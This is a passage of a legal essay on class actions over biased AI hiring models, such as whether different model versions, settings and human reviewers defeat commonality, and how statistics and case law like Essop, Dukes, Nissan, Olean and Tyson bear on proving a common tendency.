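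The claimant would not have to explain the tendency. The UK Supreme Court decided this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*. The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could apply for certain promotions. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The likelihood of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew the reason, including psychologists the Home Office had commissioned to investigate. Forty-nine employees sued, and six of them were chosen as test cases.

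The Court of Appeal had required each claimant to show why the assessment disadvantaged the group, and to show that he or she had failed for the same reason. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale said that no version of the statute had ever required an explanation of why a practice puts a group at a disadvantage: "It is enough that it does." Her example was a job that requires a high chess grade. Women have on average achieved lower grades than men, and although there is no generally accepted explanation, the requirement would put them at a disadvantage.

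*Essop* greatly helps people who complain about models, because it doesn't require them to explain why a practice disadvantages them, and even a model's developers often can't say why it prefers one résumé to another. In the Wells Fargo ruling, by contrast, Judge Donato wanted "a good explanation". The two rulings are closer than they look, though, because Lady Hale still required a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, for both the group and the individual, and warned that correlation was not enough. In *Essop* that link was very direct, because whoever failed the assessment could not apply. At Wells Fargo, human underwriters came between the software and the refusal. Even if borrowers had not needed to explain why the software disfavored them, they would still have had to show that it did.

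*Essop* was not a class action. The two sides agreed on what the practice was, and each claimant had an individual case, so the judges did not have to consider whether an unexplained disparity was enough to combine many people's claims in a single suit. An American court could accept everything Lady Hale wrote about explanations and still refuse to certify a class.

### Whether the law should give models intentions

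All these tests leave a gap where a law requires intent, because an organization might escape liability by having a model do what it could not lawfully have an employee do on purpose. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to close this gap with objective standards. They argue that AI programs have no intentions, at least not as people do, but that the law has long had two ways of handling this kind of problem. One is to ascribe an intention to someone, as when a court presumes that a person intended the foreseeable consequences of an act. The other is to disregard intentions and ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. They would use both for AI and hold the people who design, train and use a program responsible, including for "their choices to use AI in the first place".

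Ayres and Balkin's main argument is about why the law requires proof of a person's mental state. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that his words were threatening, because a purely objective test might deter others from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They add that nobody should be able to get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

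They work through defamation and copyright but not discrimination, where their approach is awkward to apply. If courts presumed that a grading model intended its foreseeable effects, almost any predictable disparity would become intentional discrimination, and the distinction between intent and disparate impact would disappear for models but not for people. A standard of reasonable care is easier to defend. It would also suit a group lawsuit, because the question of whether the employer tested the model before using it on a million people has the same answer for all of them. But it could leave applicants worse off than disparate-impact law does, since an employer could take reasonable care and still have a biased model.

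Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that the law can hold people responsible without denying that AI has intentions. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that a thing without a mind can't intend anything. They argue that legal intent has never described anyone's actual mental state, since courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and enforce contracts that one party privately meant as a joke. They conclude that a court should decide whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, based on how autonomous the system is, whether it persists toward a goal, whether it invites reliance, how opaque it is and where it is deployed. Responsibility would still fall on humans.

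The disagreement is narrower than the label suggests, because Ayres and Balkin would also have courts ascribe intentions to programs. The factors suit some systems much better than others. Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which AI agents met repeated failures, and report that none drifted from its goal. That is some evidence of purpose in an agent that works on a task for hours. A model that grades applications one at a time is not pursuing a goal, however reliably it marks older people down. Opacity and a sensitive setting would count toward treating its grades as intentional, but persistence would not. Treating its stable bias as a persistent aim would greatly overstate its similarity to the manager in Los Angeles.

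Their point about opacity could matter more in practice. They suggest that when a defendant controls a system and can't explain what it did, a court might draw an inference against the defendant, or accept weaker proof of the connection between design and harm. When Wells Fargo couldn't account for its racial gap, Judge Donato instead left the burden with the borrowers. Such an inference would help the *Mobley* plaintiffs more than any theory of machine intent.

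### Google's cookie and Australia's averages

Courts outside the United States apply different tests before they let a group sue. In England, one person can represent others who have "the same interest" in a claim without asking them first. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd wanted to represent more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that in 2011 and 2012 Google had secretly got around a privacy setting in Apple's browser and tracked them for advertising. He proposed the same sum for each user, suggesting £750, or about £3 billion in total.

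The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim because Lloyd sought a uniform sum for every user. Some people had browsed constantly during those months and others hardly at all, so Google's use of their data varied greatly. To treat them all alike, Lloyd had to claim only for what had happened to every one of them, and that was too little to justify any damages. The users still had a common interest. Lord Leggatt thought that whether Google had broken the law was a suitable question for a representative action, and that Lloyd could have asked for a declaration first and left compensation until later. Although the workaround was a deliberate choice by one company, with one design, it gave the users a common claim about lawfulness but not about loss.

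Australia's test is easier to meet. Seven or more people can sue together if their claims arise from the same, similar or related circumstances and raise at least one substantial common issue. They don't need a judge to certify the class first. The best-known Australian case about automated decisions is the class action over Robodebt, a government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments.

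The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had claimed benefits. The agency asked people like her to disprove the figure, often years later, and demanded money if they did not.

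The government asserted about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), which approved a settlement of A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The people in the class had held different jobs and received different benefits, and some had been overpaid. These differences did not affect the common issue of whether an average could prove a debt. The settlement used the same test and paid people whose debts were based at least partly on averaging.

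The case settled, so the court never ruled on that issue after a trial, though the government had conceded in an earlier case that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid. The most relevant difference between Robodebt and a trained model is that officials chose the averaging rule and wrote it down, and anyone who knew it could check a debt by dividing by 26. The victims objected to the rule itself and didn't need to show that it fell harder on one group than another. Applicants who suspect a grading model have no such rule to read, so they have to show by experiment how it responds to an early graduation year before a court can consider whether that response was lawful.

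## What must be the same across decisions: version, settings and human review

An experiment on a grading model tests one version with one set of instructions. But the applicants who want to sue together may have applied over several years, during which the developer replaced the model twice, employers changed their settings, and some recruiters followed the grades more closely than others. If all of this had to stay the same, group claims about software would be almost impossible to bring.

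How much has to stay the same depends on the claim. Illinois applicants who complain that nobody told them about the AI don't need to show anything about how it behaved. Applicants who say the model marked them down because of their age have to show how every version that graded them behaved. Courts have often had to decide whether buyers of different versions of a car have a common complaint, since carmakers also change their products every year.

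### Brakes, gearboxes and software updates

Some Nissan owners found that their automatic brakes came on for no reason at railroad crossings and in parking garages. The radar could register a low overpass as a wall. Nissan couldn't easily replace the hardware, so it released software updates in 2018 and 2019. By August 2022 about 63% of the owners had the second update. A trial judge certified ten statewide classes anyway, because all the cars had the same radar.

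In *In re Nissan North America, Inc. Litigation* (2024), a panel of the Sixth Circuit vacated that order. Chief Judge Sutton reasoned that the defect is not a common question if a reasonable jury could find one in the cars without the updates and none in the cars with them. The trial judge had thought the software differences involved a "level of specificity" he could ignore for now. Nissan had evidence that owners with newer software made fewer warranty claims. The plaintiffs' expert had driven some of the cars, but none with the second update, and asserted without support that the versions were "substantially similar".

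At the hearing, one judge had wondered what the case would mean in an age of constant updates, as Muyskens reported in *6th Circ. Judge Frets Tech Updates May Stymie Class Actions* (2024). But the panel only told the trial judge to examine the updates, not to refuse the classes. It also distinguished an earlier case, in which the Sixth Circuit had allowed a class of minivan owners whose accelerators stuck, because every van in that case had an identical throttle part. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to defeat a class just by pointing to a new version number. But plaintiffs have the burden of proof, so an untested version leaves a gap in their case.

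The full Sixth Circuit went further in *Speerly v. General Motors* (2025), by nine votes to seven. About 800,000 people in 26 states had bought cars with an eight-speed transmission that had two alleged problems. Moisture in the transmission fluid made some cars shudder, and a separate fault in the hydraulic controls made some lurch between gears. A new fluid fixed the shudder for most customers who got it. The company sent dealers 60 bulletins about harsh shifting, with less success.

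The trial judge had treated whether the transmissions were defective as a common question. Judge Sutton, again writing for the majority, held that this question was too abstract. The buyers had brought 59 claims, and "defect" meant different things in different claims. Plaintiffs had to connect each common question to something they had to prove for a particular claim. The dissenters compared the buyers to people with the same cold but different symptoms, while the majority compared them to hospital patients with different diseases, some with scurvy and others with gout.

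"Biased" can be as vague as "defective". A model might mark people down for an early graduation year and, separately, for a gap in their work history. The two tendencies might have different causes and affect different people, and a new version might remove only one of them. Applicants who combined both complaints in one class action would invite the scurvy-and-gout objection. They would do better to define the complaint narrowly, even if that makes the class smaller.

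The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lin in *Mobley*, took a similar approach in *Lessin v. Ford* in February 2026. Owners of Ford pickup trucks complained that the steering wheel shook violently, and their classes covered four design platforms across model years 2005 to 2019. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Partially Reverses Certification of Classes Challenging Ford Trucks Alleged Steering* (2026), the trial judge had relied on a precedent about a single platform and had not properly examined whether the same evidence could prove the defect in all four. The Ninth Circuit also refused to let the owners use evidence from after a truck's sale to show what Ford knew when it sold that truck. If a claim about a model depends on the employer's knowledge, a 2024 audit likewise wouldn't show what the employer knew in 2021.

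Owners did better in another case about unwanted braking, *Kathleen A. Cadena, et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2024). Judge Michael Fitzgerald of the Central District of California certified classes of people who had bought certain Accords and CR-Vs. He reasoned that a defect in Honda's software "necessarily affects all Vehicles" that have the braking system. Honda objected that the plaintiffs' expert had inspected neither the cars nor the software, but the judge let the expert rely on Honda's own documents, including a specification under which any false positive was unacceptable.

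Judge Fitzgerald's reasoning is sound for cars that run the same software. His published discussion of commonality doesn't mention whether different cars ran different versions, the issue that undid the Nissan classes five months later. The Honda classes cover eight states, and CarComplaints' *Honda Collision Mitigation Braking System Class Action Certified* reported no trial or settlement. A similar suit over Tesla's brakes has partly survived a motion to dismiss, according to Teslarati, but that ruling is little guide to whether the owners can sue as a class.

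Judge Lin addressed differences between versions in the Northern District of California's *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). Tesla had told customers that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. Thomas LoSavio, who paid $3,000 for the Full Self-Driving package in 2017, said this was false. Tesla replied that it had since upgraded the cars' computers and cameras, so the truth of the statement would need separate proof for each version. LoSavio's expert testified that the sensors in all the versions performed poorly in bad weather, and Tesla offered no expert to rebut him.

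Judge Lin certified classes covering purchases from October 2016 to July 2024. She ended the period there because Tesla took the statement off its website in August 2024, and she left out people who had bought only a cheaper package. She seems willing to group different versions together if they share the relevant flaw, and to limit a class by date and product.

LoSavio had an easier task than the *Mobley* plaintiffs, though. He needed to show that every version lacked something, which an engineer can check against a list of the car's sensors. A list of parts can't show whether a model marks older people down, so someone has to test each version or show that the versions behave alike.

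### What can change the gap

An expert can test each part of a deployed system by changing only that part and measuring how the gap between older and younger applicants changes. The usual way to measure the gap is a matched-pair test, which changes only the graduation year on an application. The expert compares gaps rather than grades because a new version might grade everyone more harshly and still lower an older applicant's chance of a good grade by the same four percentage points.

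| Part of the system | Can a difference change the gap? | How to find out | Would a narrower class help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, which change with each version | Yes, in either direction | Run the same pairs through each archived version | Yes, if records show which version graded whom |
| Instructions | Yes; a line that favors "recent experience" could create a gap | Remove the line and run the pairs again | Yes, if employers use a few standard texts |
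| Retrieved documents, such as job postings or examples of past hires | Yes, and they may change with every application | Run the pairs with a broad sample of documents | Only if the effect follows something on record, such as occupation |
| Customer configuration | Yes, especially if the model learns from the customer's own data | Test each configuration | Yes, unless every customer has a different one |
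| Cut-off score | It leaves the scores alone but changes who loses by them | Apply each cut-off to the stored scores | Yes, by range of cut-off |
| Random sampling | The draw doesn't, but the degree of randomness can | Repeat the test many times at each level | Yes, by level of randomness |
| Human reviewer | Yes; a reviewer can pass the gap on, cancel it or widen it | Compare decisions on similar applications with different grades | Sometimes |

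The software version is easier to identify for a grading model than for a car. A Nissan's version depended on whether its owner had installed the update, but a vendor that runs a model on its own servers can switch every customer on the same day. The date of an application may then identify the version, unless the vendor lets some customers keep the old one or first tries the new one on a fraction of applications. In those cases, the plaintiffs need the vendor's logs.

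Retrieved documents are more difficult because they can vary as much as the applicants do. A chatbot's input also includes each user's earlier messages, so two users seldom give it the same text. This variety doesn't matter if the gap is much the same whatever the documents say. But if the gap appears with some documents and not others, and no one can identify why, no one can sensibly say who belongs in the class.

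A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large relative difference in pass rates. Suppose younger applicants score 62 on average and older ones 60, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. At a cut-off of 50, 88.5% of the younger applicants and 84.1% of the older ones pass. At a cut-off of 80, only 3.6% and 2.3% pass. The gap shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 1.3, but the older applicants' pass rate falls from 95% of the younger applicants' rate to 63%. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 80% as a rough sign of disparate impact. The same scores could therefore look harmless at an employer that uses the lower cut-off and suspicious at one that uses the higher.

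Two people with identical applications may get different grades by chance, but the software treated them alike if it drew both grades from the same probabilities. The degree of randomness matters more, because employers may be able to choose it and it affects who is harmed. Suppose an applicant has a 52% chance of a B with a recent graduation year and a 48% chance with an early one, and otherwise gets a C. If the software draws at random, the early year lowers her chance of a B by four percentage points. If the software always picks the likelier grade, the early year means she always gets a C, while someone whose chance falls from 90% to 86% still gets a B. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but random draws spread a small risk across applicants, while always picking the likelier grade harms a few of them with certainty and many not at all.

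### Six years, three versions and two customer settings

Suppose a vendor's model graded applications for many employers from 2020 through 2025. The vendor introduced version 2 in January 2022 and version 3 in January 2024. Employers could use the standard setting or turn on another that favored recent experience. That gives six combinations, and 100,000 older applicants went through each. An expert runs 10,000 matched pairs through every combination. The table shows how much an early graduation year lowers an applicant's chance of an A or a B, in percentage points.

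| | Standard setting | "Recent experience" setting |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2020–2021) | 4 | 7 |
| Version 2 (2022–2023) | 4 | 6 |
| Version 3 (2024–2025) | 0 | 5 |

With this many pairs, chance would rarely move a figure by more than about 1.5 points. The difference between 7 and 6 may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 0 is real.

The vendor could argue that these are six different systems. That argument would be weak if the gap of zero were a gap of four. The gaps would still differ in size, which matters for damages, but the question "Does an early graduation year lower the grade?" would have the same answer for all six systems.

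The result for version 3 on the standard setting is zero, so the answer for that sixth of the class is no. Under the reasoning in *Nissan*, the question therefore isn't common to all 600,000 people. The average over the six combinations, 4.3 points, would have hidden this. The people in that sixth can easily be excluded, because the date of each application and the employer's settings identify them, and the class would still have 500,000 members.

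Those 500,000 don't all have quite the same complaint. Versions 1 and 2 marked older applicants down even on the standard setting, so everyone they graded can blame the model as the vendor built it. Version 3 did so only when an employer turned on the other setting, and the 100,000 people graded that way need a subclass. An employer may also have a good business reason to prefer recent experience, so the defense could succeed against the subclass even if it fails against the rest.

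The Sixth Circuit emphasized in *Speerly* that each subclass must qualify for certification on its own, so this one would need its own evidence and a named plaintiff who had applied to such an employer after January 2024. The majority also refused to let a judge certify everyone first and remove the people who don't belong later. Plaintiffs who think a version might be different should test it before seeking certification.

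If the vendor has deleted version 1, the expert can't run the pairs on it, but could regrade applications from 2021 with version 2 and compare the grades with the originals. If the two versions' grades matched about as often as version 2's own grades match when it grades the same application twice, for older and younger applicants alike, the tests of version 2 would be decent evidence about version 1. If the grades often differed, applicants from the first two years would have only their original grades, which can show a disparity but are much worse at showing its cause.

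### When a person makes the final decision

Recruiters are the hardest part of the system to deal with, because nobody can rerun a recruiter's decision with one feature of the application changed. How much they affect the outcome depends partly on which applications they see. In the example that began with a million applications, recruiters read the As and Bs and rarely reach the rest. If an applicant's graduation year turned her B into a C, the grade in practice decided her application, and she gets no help from recruiters who judge the As and Bs fairly.

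If recruiters read every application with its grade attached, the harm depends on how far they rely on the grade. Let *g* be the model's gap, and let *r*(B) and *r*(C) be the chances that a recruiter interviews the same applicant after a B and after a C. To keep things simple, suppose these are the only two grades at stake. The older applicants' loss of interviews is then

*g* × (*r*(B) − *r*(C)).

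If the gap is four percentage points and recruiters interview 60% of applicants after a B but 10% of the same applicants after a C, the interview rate for older applicants falls by two percentage points. If a recruiter ignores the grades, *r* is the same for both and the loss is zero. The harm a model does therefore depends on how recruiters use its grades.

Courts have seen the same difficulty with advertising, where a company shows everyone the same words but people react differently. Buyers of Folgers coffee sued over canisters that promised "up to" a certain number of cups. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, an appeals court in the Midwest, reversed the certification of a class because many buyers probably hadn't read the promise or cared about it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026). The law firm represented the coffee's seller on appeal. An employer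 can similarly argue that its recruiters never looked at the grades. But employers usually pay for such software so that recruiters will use it, and their logs should record how often recruiters departed from its advice.

Experiments suggest that people readily follow biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates' names and affiliations suggested that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People who worked alone, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one race, people favored it too, up to 90% of the time.

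This suggests that human review often passes on a model's tendency. But the study's participants were not working recruiters making real hiring decisions, and the researchers studied race, not age. The 90% figure is also a maximum. Even if people follow a model closely on average, some may hardly follow it, so plaintiffs would still want evidence about the recruiters in their case.

Professionals sometimes correct the software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made their risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree.

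But those workers had other information about each family, so a wrong score could look odd to them. A tendency to grade older applicants lower is much harder to notice, because no single grade reveals it. A careful recruiter may catch the occasional absurd grade and still make decisions that keep nearly all of the gap between older and younger applicants.

Reviewers can also add bias. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied Kentucky judges after a state law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. If recruiters treat the model's grades in a similar way, part of the final disparity comes from them, and plaintiffs who blame the model have to separate its share from the recruiters'. Judge Posner thought a similar separation was possible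 for Merrill Lynch's brokers.

Another approach, found in European data protection law, is to treat the score itself as the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union did this in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

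The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. It was concerned that people would otherwise have no protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling is a good reply to Workday's argument that it made none of the decisions, although the ruling doesn't bind American courts. The case also concerned only one woman's rights under the General Data Protection Regulation. In a group lawsuit, some lenders might have drawn strongly on the score and others not.

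American plaintiffs can get much of the same benefit by challenging the scoring step alone, as *Connecticut v. Teal* allows. Under Judge Lin's definition of the injury in *Mobley*, recruiters' decisions then matter mostly to damages. Plaintiffs who claim that people lost jobs because of the scores must still account for those decisions, but they could limit the class to employers whose settings automatically rejected low-scoring applicants, or whose logs show that recruiters almost never opened those applications.

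### When variation narrows the group and when it defeats it

Differences between versions, settings or cut-offs narrow a group rather than break it up when records show which applicants each difference affected and the plaintiffs have evidence about each remaining part of the group. Both conditions are realistic for a vendor with three archived versions and two settings, but much less so if each of several thousand customers has a model that keeps learning from that customer's data. In that case, the plaintiffs might have to sue employer by employer, unless tests on a fair sample of the models found a similar gap in nearly all of them.

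Variation defeats the group when plaintiffs would have to investigate each person just to decide which subclass she belonged to. This can happen when the gap depends on a retrieved document that nobody saved, on whether a particular recruiter looked at the grade, or on details of the applications that follow no pattern anyone can describe. A court might still order a change to the model if every member faced the same risk, but damages for the whole group would be very difficult to win.

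A lack of evidence can have the same result even when the system hardly varied, because plaintiffs must prove that the versions were alike. Judge Lin has so far put off the question of how much Workday's scoring algorithms differ, but she will probably have to deal with it at the hearing in March 2027.

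## Whether statistics about the group can prove a common tendency

Plaintiffs who can't run a vendor's software have to rely on records of who applied, roughly how old they were, what grades they got and whom the employers hired. An expert can use these records to calculate how much worse older applicants did on average. But an average for the whole group may not show a common tendency, which has to operate on each application of a certain kind. Courts have argued for years over when an average is good evidence about each member of a class, mostly in cases about wages and prices.

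### Gaps that are real but very small

An expert usually begins by asking whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose 500,000 younger and 500,000 older people apply, and the model passes 10.0% of the younger ones and 9.8% of the older ones. Even a model that ignored age would rarely pass exactly the same share of both groups. The typical size of the random difference, its standard deviation, depends on the overall pass rate (9.9%) and the size of the groups:

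√(0.099 × 0.901 × (1/500,000 + 1/500,000)) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points.

The gap of 0.2 points is about 3.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that big less than once in a thousand tries. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that chance explained it, so this gap is statistically significant. Yet the older applicants' pass rate is 98% of the younger ones', and federal guidelines treat only a ratio below 80% as a rough warning sign. If each group had only 5,000 people, the same two rates would be a third of a standard deviation apart, and the difference would not be statistically significant.

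Statistical significance measures how sure one can be that a gap exists. With enough applications, almost any gap is statistically significant, however small, and Workday's customers receive hundreds of millions of applications a year. Statisticians use a separate term, practical significance, for whether a gap is large enough to matter.

Courts disagree about whether plaintiffs must show that a disparity is large as well as statistically significant. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white ones passed a drug test that used hair samples. The First Circuit held that the difference was enough to support a disparate-impact claim because it was statistically significant. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the Tenth Circuit discounted a statistically significant but very small shortfall in the number of older workers rehired after the sale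 of an aircraft plant. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the plaintiffs had to prove different things. The aircraft workers had to prove that discrimination was the companies' regular practice, and a tiny shortfall is poor evidence of that. The police officers were challenging a test, which can have a disparate impact even if the impact is small. Applicants who challenge a grading model are in much the same position as the officers.

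But a class must show more than a gap. In the example, older applicants received 1,000 fewer passes than they would have at the younger applicants' rate. The gap is 3.3 standard deviations whether the shortfall was a few passes at every employer or all 1,000 at one employer that had turned on an unusual setting.

### How pooling can invent a disparity

Combining employers can also produce a gap that exists at none of them. Suppose two employers select applicants as follows:

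| | Younger applicants selected | Older applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

Each employer selects older and younger people at the same rate, but the combined figures show a gap of 24 percentage points, nearly twelve standard deviations, and make an older applicant's chance of selection appear less than half a younger one's. The gap arises only because most of the older people applied to the employer that selects hardly anyone. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can also hide a disparity that exists at both employers.

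Something like this could easily happen in data from a hiring platform, because older people may apply more often for senior jobs, which have fewer openings. An expert can correct for it by comparing applicants only with others who applied to the same employer, ideally for the same job. In the example, this reduces the gap to zero.

The Supreme Court majority in *Dukes* had a similar concern. Richard Drogin, the plaintiffs' statistician, had compared promotions with the pool of available women region by region, and the labor economist Marc Bendick had found that Wal-Mart promoted a lower percentage of women than its competitors. The majority replied that some managers would say the women available near their stores didn't match the regional or national figures. It held that an overall disparity "does not suffice". The law firm Goodwin (2011) read this to mean that nobody should aggregate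 statistics regionally or nationally when individual stores make the decisions. That reading is a little too broad, because the majority's complaint was that the plaintiffs had inferred something about each store from aggregate figures.

Controlling for the store, as the dissenters said Drogin had done, removes the error in the example. But the result is still a single average, and a minority of stores could account for it. The majority also objected that each manager might have had his own reason for a gap. That objection is much weaker if one model grades applicants everywhere. If a hundred employers using the same version of the model showed a similar gap, a hundred separate reasons would be an unlikely explanation, provided the expert had compared similar applicants and employers without the model didn't show the same gap.

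### Tuna prices and the assumption of a common effect

The Ninth Circuit has accepted a pooled average as class-wide evidence, in *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022). Buyers of packaged tuna sued three large producers for fixing prices. Their economist, Dr. Mangum, combined the three producers' sales in one regression. In simplified form, such a model is

price = costs, demand and other ordinary influences + *b* × conspiracy,

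where "conspiracy" is 1 during the years of collusion and 0 otherwise. The number *b* is then the average overcharge.

The producers objected that using a single *b* assumes what the buyers had to prove. If half the buyers paid 20% too much and the other half paid the right price, the model would estimate an overcharge of roughly 10%, just as it would if everyone had paid 10% too much. According to Nordby's *The Sea of Tuna Decisions*, the producers argued that 28% of the direct purchasers had not been injured. *Dueling Experts* (Panchapakesan and Choi, 2023) recounts that their expert also contended that the pooled model failed statistical tests.

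In 2021, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel vacated the certification of the buyers' classes in *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative, Inc. v. Bumble Bee Foods*. A larger panel reinstated it, eight to two. Winston & Strawn's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Panel Weighs In on Class Certification Standards* explains that, when deciding certification, a judge asks whether the evidence can answer the question for the whole class, not whether the plaintiffs would win. The experts' disagreement was a matter for trial. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in November 2022.

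A figure like 28% is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A buyer that made few purchases may show no clear overcharge even if it paid one. Similarly, if fifty older and fifty younger people applied to an employer and about half of them got good grades, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten percentage points between the groups, so an expert would almost never detect a real gap of four. Hundreds of small employers could each show no statistically significant gap even if they all used the same biased model. This is a good reason to pool their data, as long as the expert doesn't treat the pooled result as proof that the employers were alike.

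*Olean* binds Judge Lin in *Mobley* and should help plaintiffs who have a competent regression. But the tuna buyers didn't depend on the regression to show that they had something in common. Hausfeld's *Ninth Circuit rules that class can be certified without considering whether there* lists Dr. Mangum's other evidence, which included guilty pleas, the producers' business records and a test of whether different buyers' prices moved together. There had been a conspiracy, and the regression measured its effect. Economists also have a reason to expect a conspiracy among the largest sellers to raise prices for nearly everybody, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect a model that undervalues older welders to undervalue older nurses. The *Mobley* plaintiffs would therefore need a regression to prove more than it did for the tuna buyers.

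### Measuring the right harm

A good regression can still measure the wrong thing. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of monopolizing the local market and proposed four ways in which its conduct had raised prices. The trial judge let the class pursue only one of them. But the subscribers' damages model compared actual prices with those in a market where Comcast had done none of the four things. The Supreme Court reversed the class certification because the model couldn't isolate the harm attributable to the one remaining theory. In *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, the law professor Peter Salib (2022) points out that the problem was the mismatch between the model and the plaintiffs' theory, not the use of regression, which is common in antitrust suits.

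Plaintiffs who sue over a grading model could make the same mistake. Suppose employers interview older applicants ten percentage points less often than similar younger ones. Four of those points come from the model's response to graduation years, three from its response to gaps in work history, and three from recruiters. A regression on interviews would show all ten. If the plaintiffs' claim concerns only graduation years, that is more than twice the harm they can sue for. The regression would look the same if all ten points came from recruiters. The Wells Fargo borrowers' regression on loan approvals had the same weakness.

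The remedy is to measure the gap at the step the plaintiffs are challenging, which means comparing grades rather than interviews or job offers, and separating the influences on the grade if the legal theory separates them. It's also prudent to build a model from which any theory the judge rejects can be removed. The cable subscribers failed because their model didn't allow this.

### Trial by Formula

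The plaintiffs in *Dukes* wanted to use statistics to decide who should be paid, as well as whether Wal-Mart's conduct had an effect. Under a plan the lower courts had approved, a court-appointed master would have taken depositions from a sample of the women and decided whether Wal-Mart had discriminated against each one and how much back pay she was owed. The court would then have applied the results to the rest of the class.

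Suppose the master had examined 1,000 women and found that 400 had valid claims worth $20,000 on average. Every woman in the class would then have received $8,000. Wal-Mart would have paid the right total, but six women in ten would have received $8,000 they weren't owed, and the other four would have received $12,000 too little. Justice Scalia called this "Trial by Formula", and all nine justices rejected it. Wal-Mart was entitled to raise its defenses to each woman's claim, "not just the sample cases", as the law firm Proskauer put it.

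Courts had sometimes allowed such plans before. In a case against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former Philippine dictator, a jury heard the claims of 137 victims of torture, execution and disappearance and found 135 valid, according to Salib. The court used those results to calculate damages for the rest of the class. Because almost every sampled claim was valid, few people would have received money by mistake. But if only four in a hundred older applicants lose a good grade because of the model, nearly everyone in the class would receive money by mistake.

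### The pork workers' eighteen minutes

In *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), five years after *Dukes*, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict that rested on an average. Workers at Tyson's pork plant in Storm Lake, Iowa, had to put on protective gear before work and take it off afterwards. Tyson didn't pay them for all of this time and kept no record of how long it took. The workers were entitled to overtime only if the extra minutes took them past forty hours a week.

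Kenneth Mericle, an expert in industrial relations, analyzed 744 videotaped observations and estimated that workers spent an average of 18 minutes a day on the gear in two departments and 21.25 minutes in the third, where they slaughtered the hogs. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added these averages to each worker's time sheets. For a worker in the slaughter department with 39.125 hours over six days, Fox would add 2.125 hours for the gear. If Tyson had already paid for one of those added hours, the total came to 40.25 hours, and Tyson owed the worker a quarter of an hour of overtime. Fox found that 212 of the 3,344 class members had no claim because they never worked more than 40 hours in a week.

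Tyson said that the average concealed real differences. Justice Thomas agreed in his dissent because some workers took about half a minute to put on their gear at their lockers and others took more than ten minutes. By Fox's own figures, another 282 people would have had no claim if Mericle's averages were even slightly too high. The jury seems to have had doubts too, because it awarded $2.9 million when Fox's calculations supported about $6.7 million.

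Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, asked whether "each class member could have relied on that sample" if he or she had sued alone, and declined to set a general rule for or against samples. The pork workers could have relied on it because they worked in one plant, did similar work and were paid under the same policy. Tyson had also failed to keep the records that the law required, and *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946) allows workers in that situation to prove their hours by reasonable inference. If all 3,344 workers had sued separately, each would probably have had to rely on Mericle's study. By contrast, a woman who sued Wal-Mart alone could not have won with depositions about how other managers treated other women.

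According to OnLabor's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the pork workers were already subject to a common policy and used their sample only to show how much it had cost them, whereas the women in *Dukes* needed a sample to make up for the lack of a common policy.

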